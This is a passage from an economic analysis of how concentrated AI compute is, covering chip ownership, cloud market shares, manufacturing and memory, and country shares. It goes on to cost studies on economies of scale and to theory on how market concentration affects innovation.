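The 46% combines a disclosure with two guesses. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of its machine learning compute served the cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, which averages to 46%. For its Meta estimate, Epoch AI similarly guesses that the company's AI laboratory used about half of its running chips and that systems for recommending posts and advertisements used most of the rest. Epoch AI calls this split "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest because nearly all its compute was at two sites whose chip counts the company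 has described.

This table differs greatly from a ranking of owners because AI developers rent compute. OpenAI and Anthropic would be near the bottom of any list of owners, but together they used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly half of the five developers' total. Google owned about three times as much as DeepMind used. In 2026, SpaceX began renting its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, also agreed to rent a similar amount from SpaceX starting in October.

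A tenant decides what the chips compute during the contract, and the owner decides who gets them afterwards. SemiAnalysis describes five-year contracts as typical, so a large tenant can keep its access to the chips for longer than they are among the most advanced.

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is about 31% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, or 38% of what was running if chips typically took three months to install. A year earlier, their total was about 1.5 million, or 21% of the compute sold by then. Use seems to have centralised quickly, but the 2024 estimates for DeepMind and Meta are especially rough. If both were at the top of their 90% ranges, the five developers' 2024 share would have been 29%, and most of the apparent rise would disappear.

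### Cloud revenue

Synergy Research Group estimates spending on cloud infrastructure services, which include rented computing, platforms for building software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy's estimates of companies' market shares for the third quarter of 2026, and Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives them for a year earlier. Squaring a company's share gives its contribution to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

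| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Squared | Share, Q3 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 841 | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20% | 400 | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 13% | 169 | 16% | 256 |
| Sum of squares | | 1,410 | | 1,293 |

The three companies' contribution to the index fell by 117 points, or 8%. Their combined share fell from the 63% that Synergy reported in 2025 to about 61%. Their contribution fell proportionally more than their share because the largest company lost share and the smallest of the three gained it.

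The other companies add little to the index. SpaceX entered the cloud market in 2026 and already has about 3% of it, which adds 9 points. Even if companies with 4% each made up the remaining 39% of the market, they would add only 39 × 4, or 156 points, bringing the full index to about 1,450.

Rounding could account for the whole fall in the index, but only if every share were half a percentage point from its rounded value in the least favourable direction. The companies' accounts make that unlikely. The market grew 55% in a year, while Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% and Microsoft's Azure 48%. Starting from market shares of 29% and 20%, those growth rates imply new shares of 26% and 19%, which match Synergy's figures. Google Cloud's growth of 103% implies 17%, slightly above Synergy's 16%, perhaps because Google's figure includes sales of TPU systems to other data centre operators.

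The dispersal is recent. The three companies' combined share rose by about a percentage point a year, from 61% in late 2023 to 63% in late 2025, and was still 63% in early 2026. Cloud revenue and chip ownership therefore both became more concentrated over the period the ownership figures cover. Some of the apparent conflict between the two trends may disappear once Epoch AI publishes ownership estimates for 2026.

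Shares of ownership and of the cloud market can still diverge, because cloud revenue measures only the capacity that companies rent out. Suppose company A owns 60 chips and company B owns 40, and each rents out 30. At equal prices, each has half the cloud market. If A expands to 160 chips but rents out only 40, and B expands to 60 and rents out all of them, A's share of ownership rises from 60% to 73% while its share of the cloud market falls to 40%. Meta is an extreme case, with more than 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and no cloud division. Google keeps about half of its machine learning compute for its own use.

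When SpaceX began renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, cloud revenue became more dispersed, although the chips did not move or change owner. Synergy also now counts OpenAI and Anthropic as cloud providers for part of their business, although they run their models mainly on other companies' hardware. AI-specific services make up only about a third of cloud revenue, so companies' shares of it also depend on sales of databases, storage and ordinary computing.

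Chip ownership is not clearly more concentrated than cloud revenue on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Google's 25% share contributes 625 points. If the other four hyperscalers split their combined 46% equally, they would add 529, for a total of 1,154. An unequal split would raise the total, but the evidence on individual shares is too weak for a precise figure.

### All data centres

Synergy also tracks the capacity of all data centres, not just those that run AI. Hyperscale operators controlled 48% of it in spring 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026). Companies' own data centres held 32%, down from 56% in 2018. The other 20% belonged to colocation providers, which rent space to customers who bring their own servers.

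Synergy's hyperscale operators include Amazon, Google and Microsoft but may not match Epoch AI's five companies. The comparison still suggests that AI compute is more centralised than data centres in general. Hyperscale operators rent many of their buildings. Nearly 60% of their capacity, or a little under 30% of the world total, is in data centres that they built and own. While ownership was centralising, the number of large hyperscale data centres nearly tripled between 2018 and the end of 2025, to about 1,360.

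### Chip design

Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 65% of all AI compute. Its share depends heavily on the measure. Epoch AI's newer estimates, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (November 2026), show that by mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone provided 50% of the world's peak computing capacity but 73% of its agentic inference capacity. Google's TPUv7 provided about 14% of agentic inference capacity.

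The inference measure estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works with a long document already in memory. Blackwell scores well because its memory and the links between its chips are fast. But the measure covers potential throughput and doesn't account for differences in software. When Epoch AI checked it with one model, Kimi K3, the fastest Blackwell systems achieved about half the calculated throughput. Nvidia's lead in practice could therefore be smaller or larger than the 73% figure indicates, depending on how far other chips fall short of their potential.

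### Manufacture and memory

Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than any layer above it. TSMC's share of revenue among foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that it reached 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung came second with 5.9%. TSMC's share adds about 5,260 points to the foundry market's Herfindahl–Hirschman index, four times as much as the three largest cloud companies together add to the index for the cloud market.

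Counterpoint, a second research firm, similarly put TSMC's share at 73% in the second quarter and 75% in the third, up from 72% a year earlier (Lahiri, 2026, *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*). These figures understate TSMC's position in AI because they include older processes for cars and household electronics, where it has more competitors. Processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

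SK Hynix had 50% of high-bandwidth memory revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Shaik (2026), in *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026*, attributes the estimates to Counterpoint. A quarter earlier, the shares were 58%, 21% and 21%. The three companies' combined share stayed at about 100%, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from about 4,250 to 3,900 as Samsung narrowed SK Hynix's lead. One quarter is too short a period to establish a trend.

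The wider market for DRAM, the memory used to build high-bandwidth memory, is less concentrated. Counterpoint estimated the shares for the third quarter of 2026 at 38% for Samsung, 29% for SK Hynix, 21% for Micron and 9% for China's CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). TrendForce's estimates for the three leaders, in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), are within half a percentage point of these. This agreement makes the figures more credible, although both firms probably draw on many of the same company accounts.

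These components also have few buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that four US chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. US export controls had already cut off Chinese buyers. By late 2025, the four companies were also taking an estimated 80–85% of TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory.

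By contrast, the four designers used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, because makers of phones and personal computers buy them too. An AI chip designer can get more wafers by outbidding a phone maker, but to get more memory it has to take it from another AI chip designer or wait for new factories. TSMC's dominance therefore limited AI chip production in 2025 less than its market share might suggest, and less than the memory shortage did.

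### Countries

Epoch AI estimates country shares since 2022 from customs records and domestic production data, putting the United States at 72% and China at about 10%, including chips China made itself. The US share is close to the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence, because it is based on where the chips are, while the hyperscalers' share is based on who owns them.

The US share of new AI compute rose from 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the same research reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the compute, so its average chip was about half as fast as the world average.

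Estimates of China's share depend on whether they include smuggled chips. The "just over 5%" that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 excludes them, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling would add about three percentage points. At the top of the plausible range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. Smuggling also makes customs records less reliable, because many of the chips seem to pass through server makers and small cloud companies elsewhere in Asia, and the records may list them under those countries.

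Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, and neither ownership nor customs figures count these as China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds this remote access to legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on the compute that Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, was nearly the same, but ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is within a factor of ten of the truth. In the supercomputer dataset of Pilz and colleagues, China had 15% of performance and the United States about 75%. In all these sources, the United States has several times as much compute as China, but they do not support a precise ratio.

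### Shares by layer

| Layer | Measure | Share | Date | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of AI chips | H100-equivalents owned by five hyperscalers | 71% | End of 2025 | Up from 63% in early 2024 |
| Use of AI compute | H100-equivalents used by five frontier developers, compared with all sold | About 31% | End of 2025 | Probably up, from about 21% a year earlier |
| Cloud services | Revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 61% | Third quarter of 2026 | Down from 63% a year earlier |
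| All data centres | Capacity of hyperscale operators | 48% | Spring 2026 | Up, as companies' own data centres fell from 56% in 2018 to 32% |
| Chip design | Nvidia's share of H100-equivalents sold | About 65% | End of 2025 | Unclear; Google's share rose from about 13% to 19% during 2025 |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC's share of foundry revenue | 75% | Third quarter of 2026 | Up from 72% a year earlier |
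| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix's share of revenue | 50% | Second quarter of 2026 | Down from 58% a quarter earlier |
| Location by country | US share of AI compute supplied since 2022 | 72% | Mid-2026 | Up; the US share of new compute was 60–63% in 2022–2024 and 78% in early 2026 |

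## Cost studies: why large operators have an advantage

Ownership of AI compute may be so concentrated partly because large operators get more computing per dollar than small ones. Economists call this fall in unit costs as size increases economies of scale. Studies up to the 1980s looked for them in single machines. Later studies compare whole data centres, whose owners can share capacity among customers, spread fixed costs and buy on better terms.

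An operator can lower its own costs without saving society anything. If it does the same work with fewer chips or staff, the rest are free for other uses. If it only negotiates a lower price from a supplier, the supplier or its other customers bear the difference.

### Grosch's law

In 1953 Herb Grosch, an early computing specialist, proposed that a computer's power rises with the square of its cost. Kleinrock (1985), in *Distributed Systems*, writes the law as

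C = J × D²

where C is capacity, D is cost and J is a constant. The cost per unit of capacity, D/C, is then 1/√(JC), so a machine 100 times as fast does each calculation ten times as cheaply. Grosch's evidence was slight. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch recalls plotting a few points on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950, ranging from hand calculation with logarithm tables to ENIAC, an early electronic computer.

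The law favoured central machines. If ten departments each spend $100,000 on a computer, each gets a hundredth of the capacity of one $1 million machine, and all ten together get a tenth. *Centralized vs. decentralized computing* (King, 1984) calls this a "powerful incentive to centralize" and reports that until the late 1970s nearly every author on the subject concluded that centralising saved money.

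The law also influenced machine design. In a 1967 paper from IBM, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, Amdahl argued that twice the hardware in one machine should give four times the performance, while two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and give only about 1.8 times the performance.

### Tests of the law

Kenneth Knight, of Stanford's business school, tested Grosch's law on 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963. He combined about 30 characteristics of each machine into a single measure of speed, and compared it with how many seconds of use a dollar would rent. Under Grosch's law, speed rises with rental cost to the power of 2. For 1950–1961, Knight found exponents of 2.18 for commercial work and 1.92 for scientific work. For 63 machines from 1963–1967, the exponents were 2.5 and 3.1, an even greater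 advantage for large computers.

Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), a blog post reanalysing Knight's data, roughly confirmed his later figures and his early figure for commercial work. For early scientific work it found 3.56, compared with Knight's 1.92, and could not explain the difference. Both analyses found economies of scale in rental prices, not in the cost of building computers. A manufacturer could have produced the same pattern by choosing to charge less per calculation on its largest machines.

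By the 1980s there were several classes of computer. In *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985), Phillip Ein-Dor found that the law held within each class but not between classes. Across all classes together, the cost per unit of speed rose with speed, and microcomputers were among the best buys. Machines within a class probably shared a technology, so a bigger model added speed faster than cost. Microcomputers used a different technology, with the whole processor on one mass-produced chip. Kleinrock reports that Ein-Dor advised buyers to choose the smallest class that could do the job, and then the largest machine in that class.

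Later papers further weakened the case for Grosch's law. *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"* found that the law no longer applied to minicomputers, and that predictions improved when the model included whether a machine was IBM or IBM-compatible. This suggests that prices partly reflected the seller's market position. Haim Mendelson's *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) found no economies of scale, so twice the money bought twice the computing. A letter in *ACM forum* (1988) objected that this finding was a tautology because Mendelson had assumed constant returns at the start. Ein-Dor's result is the most useful of the three because it fits both the law's earlier success and the spread of small machines.

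Hardware was also becoming a smaller share of computing costs. King cites estimates that hardware cost seven times as much as software in 1955, and that by 1985 software would cost nine times as much as hardware. If hardware is a tenth of the total, halving its price saves only 5%. Small computers had hidden costs too. One university's financial administrators left the shared computer centre, bought a minicomputer and hired ten people. Within three years they had two machines, were buying a third and employed 40 people, and the shared centre had grown as well. The extra computing may have been worth the money, but it was not a cheap substitute for the central machine.

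Microprocessors displaced mainframes and minicomputers in the early 1990s, and today's large systems contain thousands of similar processors. According to Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025), these systems' economies of scale come from bulk discounts and from spreading fixed costs, not from any property of a bigger machine.

### Medium and very large data centres in 2006

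James Hamilton, an engineer who worked on data centres at Microsoft and then Amazon, compared the costs of a very large online service with those of a medium-sized one. The figures below are from his *Cloud-Computing Economies of Scale* (2010) and describe 2006.

| Item | About 1,000 servers | About 50,000 servers | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network capacity, per megabit per second per month | $95 | $13 | About 7 times |
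| Storage, per gigabyte per year | $26.00 | $4.60 | About 6 times |
| Servers per administrator | 140 | More than 1,000 | About 7 times |

*Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009), an influential early analysis of cloud computing, used this comparison to explain how a cloud company could undercut a medium-sized data centre and still make a good profit. It also mentions estimates of a three- to fivefold advantage. It extends the fivefold to sevenfold advantage to electricity, but the comparison contains no electricity prices. A separate table lists electricity at 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in Idaho and 18 cents in Hawaii, a difference due to location.

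The ratios are rough. In *Cloud Computing Imperatives* (2008), Hamilton had put the large service's storage at about $2.50 and its staffing at more than 2,000 servers per administrator. Cloudscaling's *Understanding Cloud Datacenter Economies of Scale* points out that the network prices came from just two companies. The comparison also omits servers, which made up 54% of monthly costs in Hamilton's 2010 breakdown.

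Society saves when large operators employ fewer administrators per server and waste less electricity. Hamilton reported that an average data centre drew more than 2 watts for each watt that reached its computers, while large clouds drew 1.2 to 1.5. It is less clear whether the network discount is also a saving to society, because a supplier may have offered it simply to keep its largest customer.

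Hamilton expected "a small number of large players" because a 10-megawatt data centre cost roughly $200 million. Armbrust and colleagues also expected a handful of providers. The cloud market did become concentrated, but that alone doesn't show that costs were the reason. Microsoft, which was selling a public cloud and so had a commercial interest in the case for size, suggested in *Economics of the Cloud* (2010) that private clouds might one day cost ten times as much as public ones.

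### Costs of AI data centres

AI data centres differ in that most of their cost is upfront. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $35–60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run. Over five years, running costs are about a tenth of the total, so even a large saving on staffing or network charges would barely reduce it.

Most of the money goes on chips and electrical equipment, for which the discounts for size seem much smaller than in 2006. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that an H100 costs about $30,000 and that the cost per chip is roughly constant for small purchases. *AI Greenferencing* (2025) uses $20,000 as a plausible lower bound for bulk buyers, which would be a discount of a third. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers get a much smaller discount on servers, of 5–10%. None of these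 sources compares a large and a small operator item by item, as Hamilton did, but the discounts they give are far below a sevenfold advantage.

Some savings depend more on equipment than on company size. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) finds that racks, cooling and related equipment usually cost more than electricity, and that their cost per chip falls as more chips fit into each rack. Any owner with dense racks gets this saving.

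Unit costs can also rise with scale. Large training runs need fast links between chips, extra cooling and specialised staff. GATE assumes that costs rise steeply when the whole world tries to buy much more compute at once, because chip factories can't expand quickly. A hyperscaler that buys much of the supply therefore raises prices for itself and everyone else.

### Pooling demand

Suppose 100 customers each need 100 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If each has separate machines and wants to cover demand two standard deviations above the average, each needs 200 chips, or 20,000 in total. If one provider serves them all and their demands are independent, total demand averages 10,000 chips. Its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of customers, to 50 × √100 = 500. The provider therefore needs 10,000 + 2 × 500 = 11,000 chips for the same margin,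 and average use of the chips rises from 50% to 91%.

This is a saving to society, because 9,000 fewer chips do the same work. The saving doesn't require a giant provider, though. With *N* independent customers, the capacity needed per customer is 100 + 100/√*N*, which is 132 chips for ten customers, 110 for a hundred and 101 for ten thousand. Merging ten providers with a hundred customers each would cut the chips needed by only about 6%. Pooling explains why a shared cloud can cost less than private machine rooms, but not why three companies have 61% of cloud revenue.

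Correlated demand shrinks the gain. If every pair of customers has the same correlation *r*, the standard deviation of total demand is 50 × √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*). For the same 100 customers:

| Correlation between customers | Chips needed | Saving compared with separate machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,000 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 13,300 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 17,100 | 14% |
| 1 | 20,000 | None |

Even if the correlation between customers' demand is only 0.1, a provider needs more than 131 chips per customer, however many customers join. Slides from about 2010 by O'Brien, in *Change in the Air*, show traffic to tax-filing websites rising to about ten times its normal level in tax season, and traffic to shopping sites rising to about four times its normal level before Christmas. A provider that served both could use the same servers in different months, while one that served only tax sites would gain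 little from pooling.

Ordinary servers left plenty of room for such gains. Hamilton's 2010 slides describe 10–20% utilisation as common and 30% as very good. Demand for AI services also varies. *C2CServe* (2026) examined three weeks of requests to 89 language models at the Chinese company Alibaba and found that one model's peak often fell in another's idle period. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes SLINFER, a system that runs several small and medium-sized models on the same hardware. Sharing raised the load it could serve by 47–62%, so the same load would need 32–38% fewer machines. But its designers intended it for private installations, and a company with several models can pool their demand on its own chips.

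Training clusters gain much less from sharing because they run almost constantly. If each customer's demand averages 100 chips with a standard deviation of only 5, separate clusters need 11,000 chips in total and a shared one needs 10,100, a saving of 8%. Kilcioglu, Rao and colleagues, in *Usage Patterns and the Economics of the Public Cloud*, note that firms benefit more from the cloud when they can adjust their use more. A developer can hardly adjust its use during a training run that lasts months.

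Large machines also answer requests faster, but small machines need less extra capacity to match them as the load rises. Kleinrock compared one fast machine with a set of slow ones that had the same total capacity. Ten slow machines with separate queues would take ten times as long to answer. To match the fast machine's response time, they would together need 10 − 9*u* times its capacity, where *u* is the fraction of time the fast machine is busy. That is 9.1 times the capacity at 10% use and 1.9 times at 90%.

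### In-house chips

A company pays the same large fixed cost to design a chip whether it makes a thousand or a million. Google added about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of its own TPUs in 2025. At that volume, each $1 billion of fixed cost adds about $360 per H100-equivalent. For a developer that needed only 28,000 H100-equivalents, the same $1 billion would add about $36,000 each, not counting manufacturing. It could buy the same computing power in Nvidia's B300 chips for about $17,000 per H100-equivalent.

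Whether a company can design its own chips therefore depends largely on how many it makes. Meta and Microsoft make fewer of their own chips than Google or Amazon, so they spread the fixed cost over fewer chips. The chips must also work well enough to use, and Epoch AI cautions that a price per H100-equivalent doesn't reflect differences in the stability of their software. Volume matters for designing other equipment too. *Why Scale Matters and how the Cloud Really is Different* (Hamilton, 2013) describes servers, network hardware and power systems that Amazon designed for itself.

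Only part of the benefit of designing custom chips is a saving to society. A chip that suits its owner's programs can do the same work with less silicon and electricity. Google also avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, but that money moves from Nvidia's shareholders to Google's, less whatever margin Broadcom takes. When several companies design similar chips, society pays the fixed cost of design several times, though the competition may lower Nvidia's prices.

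A high fixed cost doesn't have to keep small companies out. Armbrust and colleagues compared the cloud with chip manufacturing, where a production line cost over $3 billion in 2009 and few companies could justify one. Factories that made chips for other companies let Nvidia compete without owning a line. Google's sales of TPUs to Anthropic could similarly let other developers benefit from the design, if Google passes on some of the saving.

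### Bulk purchases, power and borrowing

Bulk orders can save resources. Hamilton notes that manufacturers will make custom designs for large buyers, and that frequent deliveries let an operator forecast its needs a week ahead instead of four to six months, so fewer servers sit idle. But in a shortage like that of memory in late 2025, large buyers' priority makes smaller buyers wait longer for chips without increasing the total supply.

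Early access to power may now matter more than cheap power. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models US data centres that run on gas or on their own solar panels and batteries, and compares them with sites connected to the grid. Starting sooner was worth more than the differences in energy cost. The one-gigawatt site above contains $12–20 billion of computing hardware. As a rough estimate, if new chips give 30% more computing per dollar each year, hardware that waits a year for power loses about 23% of its value, or $2.8–4.6 billion, which is three to five times the site's yearly running costs. An owner can avoid some of this loss by buying the chips later, but still gives up a year of revenue.

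Building a power plant adds capacity, although the energy may cost more or pollute more. Claiming an existing grid connection or a good piece of land early mostly puts one company ahead of another. If the company claims more than it needs, as the IEA says operators often do, others wait while capacity sits unused, which harms society even though it benefits the owner.

Large companies can also usually borrow more cheaply. If one borrower pays 5% on $35 billion and another pays 9%, the difference is $1.4 billion a year, more than the cost of running a one-gigawatt site. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) reports that customer commitments, new forms of financing and access to power are changing the economics of AI data centres. A smaller builder with a long contract from a hyperscaler may borrow on better terms, because lenders look at who will pay the rent. Cheaper credit is a saving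 to society only if the borrower is less likely to leave a site half-built or empty. Otherwise, a large company's other businesses absorb the risk that a lender would have charged for.

### Distance, regulation and smaller machines

Large sites have an advantage in training because their chips can exchange data faster. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* describes the "pod", a group of racks in which every chip can exchange data with every other at nearly the same speed. Links between pods are slower, and distance adds a delay that spending cannot remove. Kleinrock put the delay across the United States at 15 milliseconds. An H100 running at its peak speed could perform about 30 trillion operations in that time. Shorter waits let the same chips do more work, so the advantage of large sites is a saving to society. Developers can reduce the time lost between distant sites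 by making them exchange data less often.

A delay of 15 milliseconds matters much less when serving users than when training models, so a provider can answer requests from many places. *SageServe* (2025) moves work among three regions based on forecast demand, and gives less urgent requests to chips that would otherwise be idle. Dispersed sites can therefore still pool their capacity across regions if one company controls the software that divides the work.

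Laws that require data to stay in a country limit this advantage. If such laws split the 100 independent customers in the earlier example equally among ten countries, each country needs about 1,316 chips, and the total rises from 11,000 to about 13,200. Local providers then face less competition from a large operator abroad, but customers pay for 20% more chips.

Grid limits also favour spreading data centres out. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) links clusters of data centres to strain on regional grids, which partly falls on other electricity users. *AI Greenferencing* proposes putting small, prefabricated data centres at wind farms, where power is cheap, and accepting that chips will sometimes stop when the wind drops. Factories could mass-produce the units, so the economies of scale would come from manufacturing, and even the owner of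 a single unit could benefit.

A cloud provider's lower costs help customers only if it passes the savings on. To compare renting with owning, Armbrust and colleagues divide the hourly cost of an owned machine by the fraction of time it is in use. Suppose owning a chip costs $2 an hour and renting one costs $3. At 50% use, the owned chip costs $4 per hour of use, so renting is cheaper. Above 67% use, owning is cheaper. The customers who use their machines most are therefore the first to leave because of a provider's profit margin, if they can raise the money to build their own. Charges for moving data to another provider make leaving harder.

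The amount of hardware needed for a given AI task is also falling. The IEA estimates that energy per task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year, which implies that work that once needed a large cluster may soon fit on a few chips. SLINFER already runs some smaller models partly on ordinary processors, which raised its gain in serving capacity to 86–154%. Ein-Dor's advice to buy the smallest class of machine that can do the job suits such work well, but frontier training still needs an enormous machine.

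## Economic theory: what concentration could do to innovation

Lower unit costs help explain why a few companies own so much computing capacity, but not how those companies will use it. An owner can spend its profits on risky research or on protecting a product that already sells, and it can rent capacity to outsiders or keep it for its own laboratory. Economists have studied such choices since the 1940s, mostly for firms that compete in a single market. The choices are harder for the largest owners of AI chips, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent capacity to developers whose models compete with their own.

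### Large profits as research money

The best-known case for large firms comes from the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He traced the goods in which progress had been most obvious to large firms rather than to firms under strong competition. He concluded, as quoted by the economist William Lazonick, that the large enterprise had become "the most powerful engine" of economic progress. Research has high fixed costs, and a firm can pay them only if its prices exceed its running costs. Perfect competition removes that margin. Schumpeter therefore thought that practices that look restrictive at any one moment could raise output in the long run.

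Large firms can also bear more risk. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) points out that a corporation with many small projects acts as its own insurer. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of earning $80 million. It earns $16 million on average, but a firm that can afford only one such project has an 80% chance of losing its money. With 20 independent projects, the chance that all of them fail is about 1%. Arrow considers this an imperfect solution, because protection against failure also weakens the incentive to succeed.

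Schumpeter's argument works only if the large firm spends its profits on research. His evidence is also open to the objection that some firms became large because they had innovated earlier. The argument is weaker still for a firm that supplies its rivals, because its profits reduce what they can spend on research. If a developer pays $100 million for computing that cost the supplier $70 million, the supplier has $30 million more for research. If the supplier had charged only what the computing cost, the developer could have bought 43% more of it for the same $100 million. The larger company would not necessarily have made better use of the money.

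### The replacement effect

Arrow also made the classic argument against monopoly, that a monopolist gains less from improving its product than a newcomer would because the improvement partly replaces profits it already earns. Suppose buyers want 100 − *p* units of a computing service at a price of *p* dollars, and each unit costs $60 to supply. In a competitive industry, the price is $60 and buyers take 40 units. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $80, selling 20 units for a profit of $400.

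Now someone finds a way to supply each unit for $50. An outside inventor can charge the competitive firms a royalty of $10 a unit, which leaves the price at $60 and brings in $400. The monopolist would cut its price to $75, sell 25 units and earn $625, only $225 more than before. If the research costs $300, it is profitable for the outside inventor but not for the monopolist.

| Fall in unit cost | Gain to an outside inventor | Gain to the monopolist | Ratio |
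|---|---|---|---|
| $60 to $50 | $400 | $225 | 1.8 |
| $60 to $10 | $2,025 | $1,625 | 1.2 |

For a drastic invention like the one in the bottom row, the gap between the two gains equals the monopolist's old profit of $400. For a tiny improvement, the ratio of the larger gain to the smaller approaches 2, which is competitive output divided by monopoly output. Relative to an invention's value, monopoly therefore discourages minor improvements most.

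Arrow assumes that only the monopolist can invent in its own industry, and that an inventor in a competitive industry can collect royalties without being copied. Most AI companies are better described as temporary monopolies that newcomers can challenge, which Arrow counts as closer to competition. Cozzi (2007), in *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D*, shows that the replacement effect disappears if rivals will make the old product obsolete at the same rate whatever its owner does. The owner would then lose the old profit anyway, so that loss is not a cost of innovating. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that Arrow's ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product instead of a cheaper way to make an old one, because a newcomer has to compete with the old product while a monopolist sets both prices.

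A company that rents out chips and also runs a laboratory could also lose existing rental profit if its research reduces the compute customers need. Suppose it rents out 1,000 chips at a margin of $10 each, and its researchers find a method that halves the compute each task needs. If customers then run 1.5 times as many tasks, they need only 750 chips and the company loses $2,500 in profit. If they run three times as many, they need 1,500 chips and the company gains $5,000. The replacement effect discourages such research only where demand responds weakly to lower costs.

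### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, built a model in which competition encourages some firms to innovate and discourages others. Each industry has two firms, whose technologies are either equal or one step apart. Research raises a firm's chance of moving up a step, and a follower can also catch up by copying. If the leader moves ahead again, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology, which keeps the gap at one step. Firms with equal technology can collude to keep prices up, and stronger competition means they collude less.

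When two firms are equal, competition cuts their present profits, and each can escape it by pulling ahead. They therefore do more research. A follower earns nothing at present and hopes to catch up and share profits as an equal. Competition shrinks that prize, so the follower does less research. Let *π* be a leader's profit, *h* the rate of copying, and *c* the strength of competition, defined as 1 minus the fraction of a leader's profit that each equal firm keeps. Ignoring interest, the research rates of an equal firm (*E*) and a follower (*F*) are

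*E* = √(*h*² + 2*cπ*) − *h*

*F* = √(*h*² + *E*² + 2*π*) − *h* − *E*

The table gives their values when the leader's profit is 0.4 and the copying rate is 0.2. Total innovation includes the steps that followers take by copying.

| Share of a leader's profit that each equal firm keeps | Rate for each equal firm | Rate for a follower | Time the firms spend as equals | Total innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
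| 50% (full collusion) | 0.46 | 0.36 | 38% | 0.701 |
| 39% | 0.53 | 0.33 | 33% | 0.706 |
| 0% (full competition) | 0.72 | 0.25 | 24% | 0.681 |

As competition increases, total innovation rises and then falls. It falls partly because, under strong competition, one of two equal firms soon gets ahead, so the industry spends more time with a discouraged follower. The curve is very shallow here because the two effects nearly cancel. With a copying rate of 1.0, total innovation would instead rise all the way to full competition, increasing by almost half. The case for competition in this model is therefore stronger if AI laboratories can quickly reproduce each other's advances.

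Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, and measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin. Patenting peaked at a margin of about 5%. They estimated that an industry with a 10% margin would produce about 36% fewer citation-weighted patents than one at the peak. Because innovation can itself change competition, they also looked at changes in competition caused by privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority, and found a similar curve. Research spending followed a similar curve in a smaller sample, but the result was not statistically significant.

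AI companies are hard to place on this curve. A developer that loses money to win users has a negative margin, which counts as more competitive than perfect competition under this measure, even if only three such developers exist. The model also leaves out trade between the two firms. A cloud company whose own laboratory trails a customer still earns revenue from that customer, which weakens its incentive to catch up.

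### Selling compute to a rival

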